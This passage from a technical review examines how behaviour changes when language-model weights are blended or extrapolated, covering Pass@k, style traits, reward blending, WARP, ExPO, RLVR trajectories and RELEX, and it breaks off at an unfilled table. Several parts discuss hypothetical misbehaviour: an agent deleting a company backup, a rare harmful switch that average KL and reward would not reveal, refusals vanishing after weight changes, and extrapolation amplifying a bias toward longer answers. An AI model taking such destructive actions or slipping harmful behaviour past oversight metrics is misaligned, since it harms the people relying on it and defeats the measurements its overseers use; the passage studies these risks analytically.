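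The last figure is too imprecise to show that the skill arrives late, because the test had only 106 items. The specialist got nine more items right than the general model, and the halfway blend got three more than the general model, so the figure's 95% interval runs from 0% to 70%. Khan and colleagues also report a dip in the misleading-names skill along its path, but this results from their formula, which subtracts the lowest score on the path from the average of the endpoints. The general model scored about 33% and the specialist 82%, so an intermediate score of 51% counts as a dip because it is below their average, even though it is well above the general model's score.

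### Solving problems in several attempts

A language model that samples its answers may solve a mathematics problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, and Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is. If the success rate on a problem is ρ, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

and a benchmark reports the average over its problems. Models with the same Pass@1 can have very different Pass@k. One that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@4 of 50%. One that solves every problem half the time also has a Pass@1 of 50%, but its Pass@4 is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%.

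Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Longer training kept raising Pass@1, but Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early and then fell. They blended the checkpoint from the end of the first pass with later ones. Some blends had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. An even blend worked reasonably well on every dataset they tried. When a scoring model or a majority vote picked the final answer on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, the even blend of Gemma did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint.

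The distribution of success rates explains the pattern. As training went on, more problems had a success rate close to 0 or close to 1, because the model settled on one solution to each problem, right or wrong. Dang and colleagues prove that average Pass@k is at most

1 − (b² + v)^(k/2)

where b is the average failure rate and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. Training lowered b but raised v. Blending lowered both. Sampling at a higher temperature, the usual way to get more varied answers, lowered v but raised b.

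This is good evidence that a blend can solve problems better than either endpoint, but weaker evidence about the shape of the change. The graphs plot Pass@1 against Pass@k for each blend and don't plot either score against α, so they don't show how wide a transition is. Both endpoints also came from supervised fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only afterwards, and starting from the blend they reached a higher Pass@1 with less data than when they started from either the early or the late checkpoint.

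### Single items under a smooth average

Several studies have counted how many individual answers flip while average accuracy changes smoothly. The clearest count comes from the path between Laya's original weights and its general fine-tuned version. The table below shows accuracy on 743 English questions, and its last column also includes 322 questions in other languages.

| α | Accuracy (%) | Decisions that differ from the fine-tuned model's (%) |
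|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 | 26.7 |
| 0.1 | 79.1 | 21.3 |
| 0.2 | 82.1 | 18.1 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 91.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 91.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 92.6 | 0 |

Accuracy rises early, with a transition width of about 0.56. The disagreement shrinks more evenly, with a width of 0.79, almost exactly the width of a straight line, as expected if the answers switched one by one at points spread along the path. Between α = 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy changes by only 0.4 points, but at least 2.5% of the decisions change.

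Khan and colleagues also blended two versions of Laya that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Both endpoints scored 92.6%, and accuracy stayed almost flat between them, never falling below 91.9%. Yet the endpoints disagreed on 8.3% of decisions, or about 88 of 1,065. The midpoint differed from one endpoint on 4.2% of decisions and from the other on 4.7%. These shares add up to 8.9%, only slightly more than 8.3%, so nearly all of the midpoint's decisions match one endpoint or the other.

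*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) examined updates to text classifiers, such as those that sort requests to a voice assistant. It counted "negative flips", the items that the old model classified correctly and the new one did not, which are the changes users would notice most. Interpolating between the old and new models' weights cut negative flips by up to a factor of three with no loss of the new model's accuracy, so the interpolated and new models made quite different sets of mistakes despite having the same score.

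Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong largely cancel in overall accuracy. In the experiments of Kiss and colleagues, roughly 60 of 10,000 images went from being misclassified to correctly classified, and 40 went the other way, for a net gain of about 0.2 percentage points. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found a similar balance when language models' weights were stored at lower precision. Its explanation is that models tend to favour their chosen answer by a larger margin when it is correct, so correct answers change less often. Wrong answers change more often, and enough of them change to the correct option to roughly offset the correct answers lost.

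These counts record only which option came top, so they don't show whether anything inside the model changed quickly. Showing that would require tracking the probability of the correct answer on each item from one α to the next. Dang and colleagues had suitable data in their 100 samples per problem, but they published the spread of success rates for a few models, not the curve for each problem. The tasks are also narrow. Each has an answer that can be marked right or wrong, and none requires a model to keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles.

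## Style, preferences and other graded traits

Replies can be polite to different degrees, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem is right or wrong. When researchers interpolate between models that differ in a graded trait such as politeness, the average score for that trait usually changes gradually with α.

### Five traits of style

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis measured politeness, formality, simplicity, sentiment and humour. For each trait, they trained two LoRA adapters for Meta's open Llama-2-7B model on text from opposite extremes. For simplicity, one adapter was trained on very easy short stories and the other on chapters of novels. Blends of each pair then generated three continuations for each of 1,000 story prompts. A separate classifier for each trait scored every continuation from 0 to 1 by the probability that it belonged to the upper extreme.

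All five average scores rose smoothly with α. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly linearly, while sentiment and humour levelled off near the extremes. Some levelling off is expected because the classifier's score is a probability and so flattens near 0 and 1. The sentiment adapters were also trained for 20 passes through their data and the others for only one, which may have pushed the sentiment endpoints further apart. But humour levelled off too, even though its adapters were trained for only one pass, so longer training can't be the whole reason.

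They also trained intermediate models directly, on data in which a share α of the documents came from the upper extreme. The blends' scores differed from those of the corresponding trained models by 0.051 on average, ranging from 0.006 for formality to 0.105 for humour. The difference was 0.109 for a form of output mixing that shifts the base model's logits by the difference between the two endpoints' logits. On the larger Llama-2-13B, the two methods performed similarly, with differences of 0.053 for the blends and 0.058 for output mixing.

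This agreement covers only average scores. A model trained on half polite and half impolite text may be polite in half its responses or moderately polite in all of them, and a blend could match its average in either case.

### Blending models trained on different rewards

Style adapters learn from example text. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, tested whether blending also works between models trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. People want different things from a model, and the standard way to serve them is to train a new model for each weighting of the rewards. The paper's method uses less compute because it trains only one model per reward, from a shared starting point, and then blends the models' weights.

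Rame and colleagues judged the blends by the Pareto front. A model is on the front if no other model scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. Suppose three models score (5, 1), (3, 4) and (2, 3) on two rewards. The third is off the front because the second beats it on both rewards. The first two are on the front because each scores higher than the other on one reward. In practice nobody knows the best scores any model could reach, so Rame and colleagues used the separately trained models as their reference.

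They stated two working hypotheses. The first is that on every reward R, a blend scores at least the weighted average of its endpoints:

R(θ(α)) ≥ (1 − α)R(θ₀) + αR(θ₁)

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the two reward-trained models, not the model both were trained from. The second hypothesis is that the interpolated models trace out the Pareto front.

In one language experiment, Rame and colleagues trained two copies of LLaMA-7B to write one-sentence summaries of Reuters news articles, rewarding one for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the article. They then varied α from 0 to 1 and plotted one reward against the other. The blends lay above the straight line between the endpoints and close to the models trained on weighted sums of the rewards. The area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for the blends and 0.340 for the separately trained models. On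 summaries of Reddit posts, the blends did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. The second hypothesis therefore held approximately.

The first hypothesis matters more for abruptness. If r(α) is the share of a reward's total rise that a blend has achieved, the hypothesis amounts to r(α) ≥ α. At α = 0.5 the blend must have at least half of the rise, so the reward can't stay low until the middle of the path and then jump, and a sudden rise from a low level could only come at the very start.

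A front above the straight line doesn't establish this hypothesis, though Rame and colleagues count it as support. Suppose the endpoints score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the blend at α = 0.5 scores (0.95, 0.10). That point is above the line, yet the second reward has risen only a tenth of the way. A late switch could therefore go unnoticed in a plot of one reward against another.

Their image-captioning experiment is better evidence because it plots the scores against α. One endpoint was trained on BLEU-1, which measures how many of a caption's words occur in human captions, and the other on ROUGE, which measures how much of the human captions' wording it reproduces. Apart from noise, each score moved steadily in one direction as α increased. The BLEU-1 curve was roughly straight and the ROUGE curve roughly quadratic.

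Their theory predicts a quadratic curve because it assumes that each reward falls with the square of the distance from its own best model. Moving from θ₀ to θ₁ then raises the second reward by a fraction 1 − (1 − α)² of its total rise, which is 75% at the midpoint, and the transition width is 0.63. The first reward also keeps 75% of its advantage at the midpoint, so the front bulges outwards. They also proved a limit on how far the blends can fall short of the best possible model. If the two rewards' curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 in every direction, a user who weights the rewards equally loses at most 2.8% of the gap between the endpoints' scores. With a factor of 10, the limit is 17%. The theory doesn't explain why the change is gradual, because it assumes a quadratic, which has no sharp bends. That assumption is reasonable only when the endpoints are close together.

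Blending worked less well when the rewards conflicted. Training on METEOR, another caption score, worsened the other scores, and models trained on a weighted sum of METEOR and ROUGE did better than blends. Rame and colleagues expect the weakest results from directly opposed rewards, which should drive the endpoints further apart. Barriers can appear even without opposed rewards. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports clear peaks in the loss midway along straight lines between LoRA adapters for a Qwen 2.5 model, although curved paths avoided them.

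### Blending back towards the starting model

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a later project with the same lead researcher, examined the path between a model and its own further-trained version. A path between two reward-trained models doesn't cover this case. The researchers trained two copies of Google's Gemma 7B by reinforcement learning from human feedback and merged them along an arc. Finally, they blended the merged model back towards the supervised fine-tuned model they had started from, at α = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

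For each blend they measured the reward and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a model π and a starting model π₀, it is the average of

ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

over responses y that π writes. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. If the starting model answers "Yes" half the time and the trained one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. In longer responses the contributions of the tokens add up.

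As α fell, the KL divergence shrank proportionally more than the reward. The blends therefore had higher rewards than checkpoints with the same divergence from the reinforcement learning runs. Ramé and colleagues usually started another round of training from the blend at α = 0.3.

Simple calculus gives a similar result. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the starting model, so for small changes it grows with the square of α. Reward has no such minimum there and grows roughly in proportion to α. Under these approximations, the blend at α = 0.3 keeps 30% of the reward gain with only 9% of the divergence. The approximations get worse as the models move apart. The reward also becomes less reliable, since Ramé and colleagues' reward model tracks human preferences well only at low KL divergence, as they note.

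Neither measure would reveal a rare switch. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity to do something harmful, and the probability that it does so jumps from 0.1% to 99.9%. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 6.9, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.007. For comparison, Ramé and colleagues let training runs continue until the divergence reached 200. Average reward would also barely change, unless the reward on that prompt changed enormously.

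### Traits that change together

Traits are entangled when changing one trait's coefficient also changes another trait. To measure this, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis blended pairs of traits in equal parts. They held one trait at its upper extreme, moved the other across its full range, and recorded how much the first trait's score shifted. Of the 20 average shifts, 18 were below 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. The largest was 0.038, in sentiment as humour varied. They attribute this independence to the adapters' weight differences, most of which were close to perpendicular to one another.

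Some traits interacted in mixtures of three models. Models trained for other traits sometimes also scored high on formality or humour, so the mixtures were more neutral than their component models. A trait generally kept responding as expected until a correlated trait made up more than about 40 to 60% of the mixture.

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards high and low levels of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They scaled the difference between each fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights by a factor α, from 0.1 to 2.0. They then interviewed the resulting models with a 44-item questionnaire and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. The correlation between α and the trait's score was above 0.9.

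A correlation that high does not rule out an abrupt change. A perfect step in the middle of an evenly spaced range has a correlation of 0.87 with α, and a linear change confined to the middle fifth of the range has a correlation of 0.92. One has to look at the curve itself to tell these shapes apart.

When Sun and colleagues added all five personality differences at once, the average correlation fell to 0.58. They attributed the drop to overlap between the ten weight differences, which had cosine similarities above 0.3 (perpendicular differences would have 0). Randomly dropping half of each difference and doubling the rest raised the correlation to 0.65, which fits that explanation. However, they had also cut the range of α to between 0.1 and 0.4, because larger combinations made the model worse at following instructions. A smaller range produces less change relative to the noise, which lowers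 a correlation even without interference.

The method gave less regular results on another model and questionnaire. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) applied it to Qwen3-14B and the Myers-Briggs categories to compare it with their own method. The correlation between requested and measured trait levels was 0.84 for thinking and for feeling, but −0.15 for intuition, and 0.62 overall. Their own method, which blends several checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run in learned proportions, reached 0.79 for intuition and 0.88 overall. So blends of these checkpoints can produce intermediate levels of intuition, but scaling one weight difference did not produce them in the right order. The questionnaire may have added some irregularity, because its scoring leaves out neutral answers. If a model is neutral on all but two items, those two determine its whole score.

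One way to reduce overlap is to take the difference in weights between a model fine-tuned to show a behaviour and one fine-tuned to show its opposite. Whatever both training runs taught, such as a conversational format, should largely cancel out. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (ICLR 2026) adds this difference to a model's weights or subtracts it from them. The method reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the Alignment Forum post *steering language models with weight arithmetic*, it is unclear how far such steering generalises, and it may miss subtle kinds of misalignment.

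### Why the curves look gradual

Style traits show up in many word choices, so averaging over those choices smooths the trait's curve within a single reply, just as averaging over prompts does. If a reply has 50 places where the model can use a polite or a blunt phrase, the share of polite phrases can rise gradually even though each choice switches sharply at its own value of α.

The transition width depends on the scoring as much as on the trait. Suppose instead that the probability of the polite phrase rises steadily from 20% to 80% in all 50 places, independently in each. The expected share of polite phrases has a transition width of 0.8. If a judge calls a reply polite whenever more than half of its phrases are, the proportion of replies judged polite has a width of only about 0.3. With 500 phrases, the width is about 0.1. A longer reply gives the judge more evidence, so the proportion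 judged polite changes more abruptly even though the model's wording changes at the same rate.

In real text the choices depend on each other, because a language model picks each word based on the ones before it. A reply that opens rudely will probably stay rude. The first few words might then set the tone of the whole reply, and politeness would behave like a response mode. The spread of scores at a single α would show whether this happens. With 50 independent choices at 50%, the share of polite phrases has a standard deviation of 0.07 from one reply to the next. If half the replies are wholly polite and half wholly blunt, the standard deviation is 0.5. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis had 3,000 continuations at each α, which is enough to check, but they published only averages.

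### Traits shown in a single act

Some traits show up in a single decision, such as whether an agent with access to a company's files deletes a backup. Because there are no other word choices to average over and a deletion can't be mild, the agent can be "half as destructive" only if it deletes the backup half as often.

The frequency of deletion may still change gradually. For example, if the log-odds of deletion rise linearly and the probability goes from 5% at one endpoint to 85% at the other, the transition width is 0.66. The transition is narrow only if the endpoints strongly favour opposite choices. In that case, no intermediate behaviour within a response makes the change more gradual.

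No published sweep compares a style trait with a decisive act of this kind. The closest evidence comes from robotics. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They used reinforcement learning on two tasks to train an adapter, with only 256 trainable parameters, that makes the arm carry objects higher. They then scaled the adapter by α and also tested the robot on eight other tasks, each of which it either completed or failed.

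At α = 1 the robot carried objects 65 mm higher in the trained tasks, but its success rate on the other eight tasks fell from 96% to 54%. At α = 0.6 it carried objects 32 mm higher and still succeeded on 93% of attempts at those eight. The first 60% of the path therefore produced about half of the height increase but only 3 of the 42 percentage points of lost success. This pattern is plausible for a physical task, because a small drift from the gripper's usual route has no effect until the gripper misses the object.

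A second adapter of the same size behaved differently. It was trained by evolutionary search, which tries many random variations and moves towards the best ones. The table shows how much carry height had increased when each adapter's success rate on the eight other tasks reached a given level. Increases are measured in units of the normal spread of carry heights, which is about 22 mm on the trained tasks.

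| Success on the other tasks | Height gain, reinforcement learning | Height gain, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (no adapter) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.65 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| At α = 1 | 2.93 (54% success) | 5.78 (24% success) |

Success fell to 75% after 80% of the change in height with the reinforcement learning adapter, but after only 23% with the evolutionary one. Both adapters changed the same trait in the same robot, so a steady curve for the trait did not indicate where the pass-or-fail outcome would change. Tcheng and Zhu averaged success over the eight tasks, with 50 starting positions for each, so these figures would not reveal a task that failed abruptly at its own value of α.

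## Going beyond the trained model

The blending formula can also be used with α greater than 1. A researcher can then move the weights further in the direction of training and see whether a trait keeps growing, levels off or is lost as the output becomes nonsense. A behaviour that is nearly absent at α = 1 might also appear at a slightly higher α.

### How ExPO works

Zheng and colleagues noticed that blends of a supervised fine-tuned model and its preference-trained version usually scored between the two on a reward model. They then treated the preference-trained model as if it were itself a blend, lying between the fine-tuned model and some better model that nobody had trained. Solving the blending formula for that better model gives

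θ(α) = θ₁ + (α − 1)(θ₁ − θ₀), with α > 1

where θ₀ is the fine-tuned model and θ₁ the preference-trained one. ExPO finds α by trial. For each pair of models they built versions at α = 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, had each answer a development set of instructions, and kept the version whose answers a separate reward model scored highest. That reward model had played no part in training any of the models, which makes it less likely that extrapolation was only exploiting its quirks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the search needs one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

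They tried this on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model judges whether a response is better than one written by GPT-4. The judge tends to favour long answers, and a "length-controlled" win rate corrects for this. That rate rose for all twelve models, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points and by 2.1 on average. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly overall, so the extra step did not harm the models' general abilities.

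### Testing the argument for it

The justification is the straight-line approximation that also explains why short interpolation paths are smooth. Let Ω measure how well a model matches human preferences, and let Δ = θ₁ − θ₀. Then

Ω(θ₁ + (α − 1)Δ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + (α − 1)∇Ω(θ₁)·Δ

If the slope ∇Ω(θ₁)·Δ is positive, a small enough step along Δ past the trained model increases alignment. The argument's premises are that alignment rises along Δ, the step is small, and training stopped short of the peak.

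Zheng and colleagues support the premise of rising alignment by assuming that Ω increases steadily from θ₀ to θ₁. This assumption isn't quite enough, because the premise depends only on the slope at α = 1. For example, the quadratic curve that Rame and colleagues predicted for rewards, 1 − (1 − α)², rises along the whole path but is flat at α = 1. In the CLIP experiments, ImageNet accuracy was already falling at that point.

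Extrapolation does not help with every pair of models. Extrapolating from a pretrained Mistral model through its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because instruction tuning does not optimise for human preference. But a model that has learned to follow instructions presumably scores higher than one that hasn't, so the reward may well have risen between the two models and stopped rising before the instruction-tuned one. Extrapolation also brought no benefit for a pair of OpenChat models or a pair of Google's Gemma models. In each pair, neither model was known to be a further-trained copy of the other. When the two models came from different pretrained models, the extrapolated model easily collapsed.

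The data-size experiment more strongly challenges the premise of a small step. Zheng and colleagues started with a fine-tuned model that had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7% and trained it with DPO on different shares of the same preference data. They then extrapolated each resulting model. The last column below gives the α at which a straight line from 8.7% through the trained model's score would reach the extrapolated score.

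| Share of the data | Trained model (%) | After extrapolation (%) | α implied by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 | 15 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 | 1.3 |

The model trained on 20% of the data gained twice as much win rate from extrapolation as from training, and ended above the fully trained model's 17.3%. Either the extrapolation was about twice as long as the training step, or the win rate rose faster than linearly. Measuring in log-odds, which allows for the S-shape of a win rate, only lowers the implied α from 3.0 to 2.4. A first-order argument about small steps doesn't predict a gain this large. It may still hold loosely, because a model trained on less data has probably moved less, and three times that distance can still be short.

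There is good evidence that training stopped short of the peak, meaning the highest score from a reward model or a GPT-4 judge. These scores are a stand-in for what people prefer. Extrapolation improved even the fully trained model by 2.8 points. More training on the same 20% of the data, through a higher learning rate or extra passes, raised the reward before extrapolation. But it lowered the best reward after extrapolation, so extrapolation reached models that harder training did not. ExPO searches for α using about 1,000 development examples that the other models were not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues trained the other models further on those examples, ExPO was still well ahead.

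These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper. The published version, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the model that beat the fully trained one as having had 20% of the training steps, rather than 20% of the data as in the earlier version. The two can differ because training schedules often lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a run cut off early never reaches that stage.

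### Longer answers

Extrapolation amplifies everything that lies along Δ, including unwanted habits. In the preference data, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model could learn that longer answers are better. For the model trained on 40% of the data, a very small step past α = 1 made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. Models trained with higher learning rates or for more passes behaved the same way. The highest rewards typically came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens, well above the average length of the preferred answers.

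The twelve open models show the same side effect. Their uncorrected win rates rose by 4.4 points on average, about twice the length-controlled gain. For the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, the uncorrected rate rose by 10.1 points and the length-controlled rate by only 2.4.

Answer length can rise steeply even when the model itself changes gradually. If a model has the same probability q of stopping after every token, its answers average 1/q tokens, so q = 1/300 gives 300. If the log-odds of stopping fall linearly as α grows, the average length grows exponentially, doubling each time the log-odds fall by about 0.69. In real answers, the probability of stopping depends on what has been written so far, but the same exponential effect would make length change more sharply than the preferences behind it.

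### Where extrapolation breaks down

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis extended their five style paths in both directions. Most style scores kept changing predictably between about α = −1 and about α = 2. Outside that range, the scores changed erratically, and the models' perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose sharply.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

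perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 20% has a perplexity of 5, and one that gives them 10% has a perplexity of 10. Everywhere between the endpoints, the blends' perplexity was either between those of the two trained models or better than both.

The limits of −1 and 2 apply to paths between models trained for opposite styles, not to ExPO. On the path from impolite to polite, the model at α = 2 is the original Llama plus twice the polite adapter minus the impolite one. If the two adapters are equally large and perpendicular, that model is √5, or about 2.2, times as far from the original Llama as either trained model. An ExPO model at α = 1.5 is only 1.5 times as far from its starting point as the trained model is.

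Perplexity climbs sharply partly because it is the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose the loss rises smoothly past the trained model (α = 1), by 0.5(α − 1)². Perplexity is then multiplied by 1.6 at α = 2, by 7.4 at α = 3 and by 90 at α = 4, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph somewhere after α = 2. Plotting the logarithm of perplexity shows whether the loss itself rises abruptly.

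Perplexity helps distinguish a collapse of the model from a switch in the trait, which trait scores alone cannot do. A politeness classifier returns a number between 0 and 1 for any input, including gibberish, so its score can jump when the text stops making sense. A refusal rate can drop to zero for the same reason. In a switch, one behaviour changes while the model still writes readable text, predicts ordinary prose about as well as before and solves unrelated problems at its usual rate, whereas in a collapse all three abilities deteriorate over the same range of α.

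No single metric reliably shows whether a model is still coherent. A model that has shifted towards very simple stories may predict encyclopaedia articles worse while remaining coherent. Measuring the perplexity of the model's own output with a second model can make a broken model look coherent, because repetitive text is easy to predict, as the failed DistilGPT-2 blends of Rofin and colleagues showed. It helps to score the trait only on responses that a reader would call coherent, and to report how many there are. It also helps to test the model after moving its weights the same distance in a random direction. If that destroys the behaviour too, its disappearance is little evidence about the trait. This check is especially important for refusals, which can survive small changes to the weights and vanish after larger ones (the region where they survive is sometimes called a safety basin).

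### Nearly straight lines in reinforcement learning

ExPO's experiments used models produced by preference training. Research published in 2026 examined how the weights change during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints throughout twelve RLVR runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training and computed R², the share of the variation the line explains. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every run. It stayed high when they raised the learning rate tenfold, replaced the usual optimiser with a simpler one, or began from a model with no supervised fine-tuning.

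The researchers did the same for the model's outputs. They had the starting model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems, then recorded the log-probability that every later checkpoint gave to each token in those solutions. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, "alternatively" became less likely, and the probabilities of most tokens inside calculations hardly changed.

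An R² of 0.7 is a lenient standard for calling a change linear. A weight that stayed constant for half the run, jumped, and stayed constant for the other half would score 0.75. The examples Wang and colleagues plot do look like steady drifts, but the threshold alone would not exclude an abrupt jump.

Their explanation is that the reward is noisy. Each solution receives a single reward, so each update pushes good and bad tokens alike, and only the patterns common to many successful solutions add up over time. They prove that the updates stay close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of the successful responses at the start. The proof assumes that each response's gradient barely changes during training, which already accounts for much of the straightness. An experiment gives the explanation some independent support. Adding random sign flips to supervised fine-tuning raised its median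 R² from 0.43 to 0.58, though this is still well below the reinforcement learning runs. The comparison is also loose because the supervised run used a different model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the others.

If the weights keep moving in one direction during training, a researcher can extrapolate to later weights instead of training further. Wang and colleagues took the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 of one run and extended the line between them. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose up to about step 900 and then fell. Step 900 corresponds to α = 3, far outside the range ExPO searched for its twelve open models. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with the distance extrapolated.

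Returning to real training at intervals helped. When cycles of 20 training steps and a 100-step jump were repeated, the model passed 38% on the same competition after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed about 1,100. During training itself, the weights stopped following a straight line near the point of entropy collapse, when a model becomes so sure of its choices that its answers lose their variety. Its text can remain coherent, so this differs from collapse as used elsewhere in this report. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the weights left the line before or after entropy collapsed.

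### RELEX and the single direction

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, estimate the direction from many checkpoints instead of two. Their method, RELEX, handles each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the starting weights from every checkpoint saved so far.
2. Find the one direction v that accounts for as much of these differences as possible.
3. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along v, which gives one number c per training step.
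4. Fit a straight line, c = at + b, and read off its value at a later step.
5. Add that multiple of v to the starting weights.

Keeping only one direction gives a rank-1 approximation of the path through training. Unlike a rank-1 LoRA adapter, this approximation does not limit the rank of the weight-change matrix at any single step.

For most matrices, a straight line fit c with an R² above 0.98. Much of that regularity would appear even if training were a random walk. In a random walk with far more weights than checkpoints, c follows a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96. The leading direction would also account for about 84% of the variation in the top five directions, compared with 81% in the only matrix for which the paper reports this figure.

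The accuracy of the predicted models is much stronger evidence, because a random direction would not make a model better at mathematics. After observing 15 to 20% of training, RELEX produced versions of three Qwen models that scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. Full training gave 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5%. ExPO's two-checkpoint formula, given the same amount of training as RELEX, reached 67.7%, 82.7% and 85.5%. When a cubic curve replaced the straight line, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 0.2% by step 300.

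### Steady weights, uneven behaviour

If training moved every weight in a straight line at constant speed, the checkpoint after a fraction α of the steps would be exactly the blend at α, and a curve of behaviour over training would also be a curve over α. Real training only approximates this, but RELEX's predictions satisfy it because each predicted weight is a linear function of the target step. All the predictions from one observation window therefore lie on a single straight line. Wei and colleagues' tests of these predictions amount to a sweep along α, although the starting model may lie slightly off the line.

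The table shows accuracy on MATH for predictions made from the first 75 steps.

| Model | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 79.6 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 78.3 | 50.4 |

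If step 500 is the second endpoint, step 100 is at about α = 0.2. By then the three models had made 72 to 84% of their total accuracy gain. Accuracy rose unevenly even though the weights moved at a constant rate, so behaviour does not necessarily change linearly when the weights move in a straight line.

The largest model's accuracy fell past step 500. At step 1,000, or about α = 2, it solved 50.4% of the problems, fewer than before any reinforcement learning. The model had probably suffered general damage, since it had lost abilities it started with. But Wei and colleagues measured only accuracy on these distant models, so a failure to finish answers or format them properly could have contributed.

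Errors in the estimated direction explain some of these failures. When extrapolated to step 1,000, the largest model scored 85.6% with 125 observed steps but only 22.7% with 50. Qwen3-4B, however, scored 50.9% with 125 observed steps and 78.3% with 50, so observing more steps doesn't always give a safer direction. According to the paper's summary, performance continues to improve when extrapolating from the first 50 steps to step 1,000, but in the paper's results for those extrapolations, all three models did worse at step 1,000 than at step 500.

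Behaviour can also change abruptly when log-probabilities change linearly. Suppose a token's log-probability rises at a constant rate, taking its probability from one in a million to 10%. The probability is 0.1% after 60% of the run and 1% after 80%, so nine-tenths of the rise comes in the last fifth.

Tracking the log-probability would reveal the trend early, but only for text the researchers thought to measure. Wang and colleagues tracked tokens in solutions that the starting model had written. If reinforcement learning teaches a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, those solutions are unlikely to contain it, and the smooth curves measured on them would look the same whether the behaviour arrived gradually or all at once.

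## Switching between response modes: explicit reasoning and refusal

Whether a model reasons at length, answers immediately or refuses often depends on only a few tokens, so abrupt changes along an interpolation path are most likely to appear in these response modes. Researchers have published interpolation sweeps for two of them, explicit reasoning and refusal.

### Blending a direct model with a reasoning model

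Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, comes in two versions. The Instruct version answers directly. The Thinking version writes out its reasoning, ends it with a closing tag and then gives its answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, interpolated between their weights, with α as the Thinking model's share. On their measure of weight difference, the two versions are closer to each other (0.027) than to the pretrained model they share (0.056 for one and 0.064 for the other), so they probably had much of their later training in common.

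The table shows results on the 2025 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

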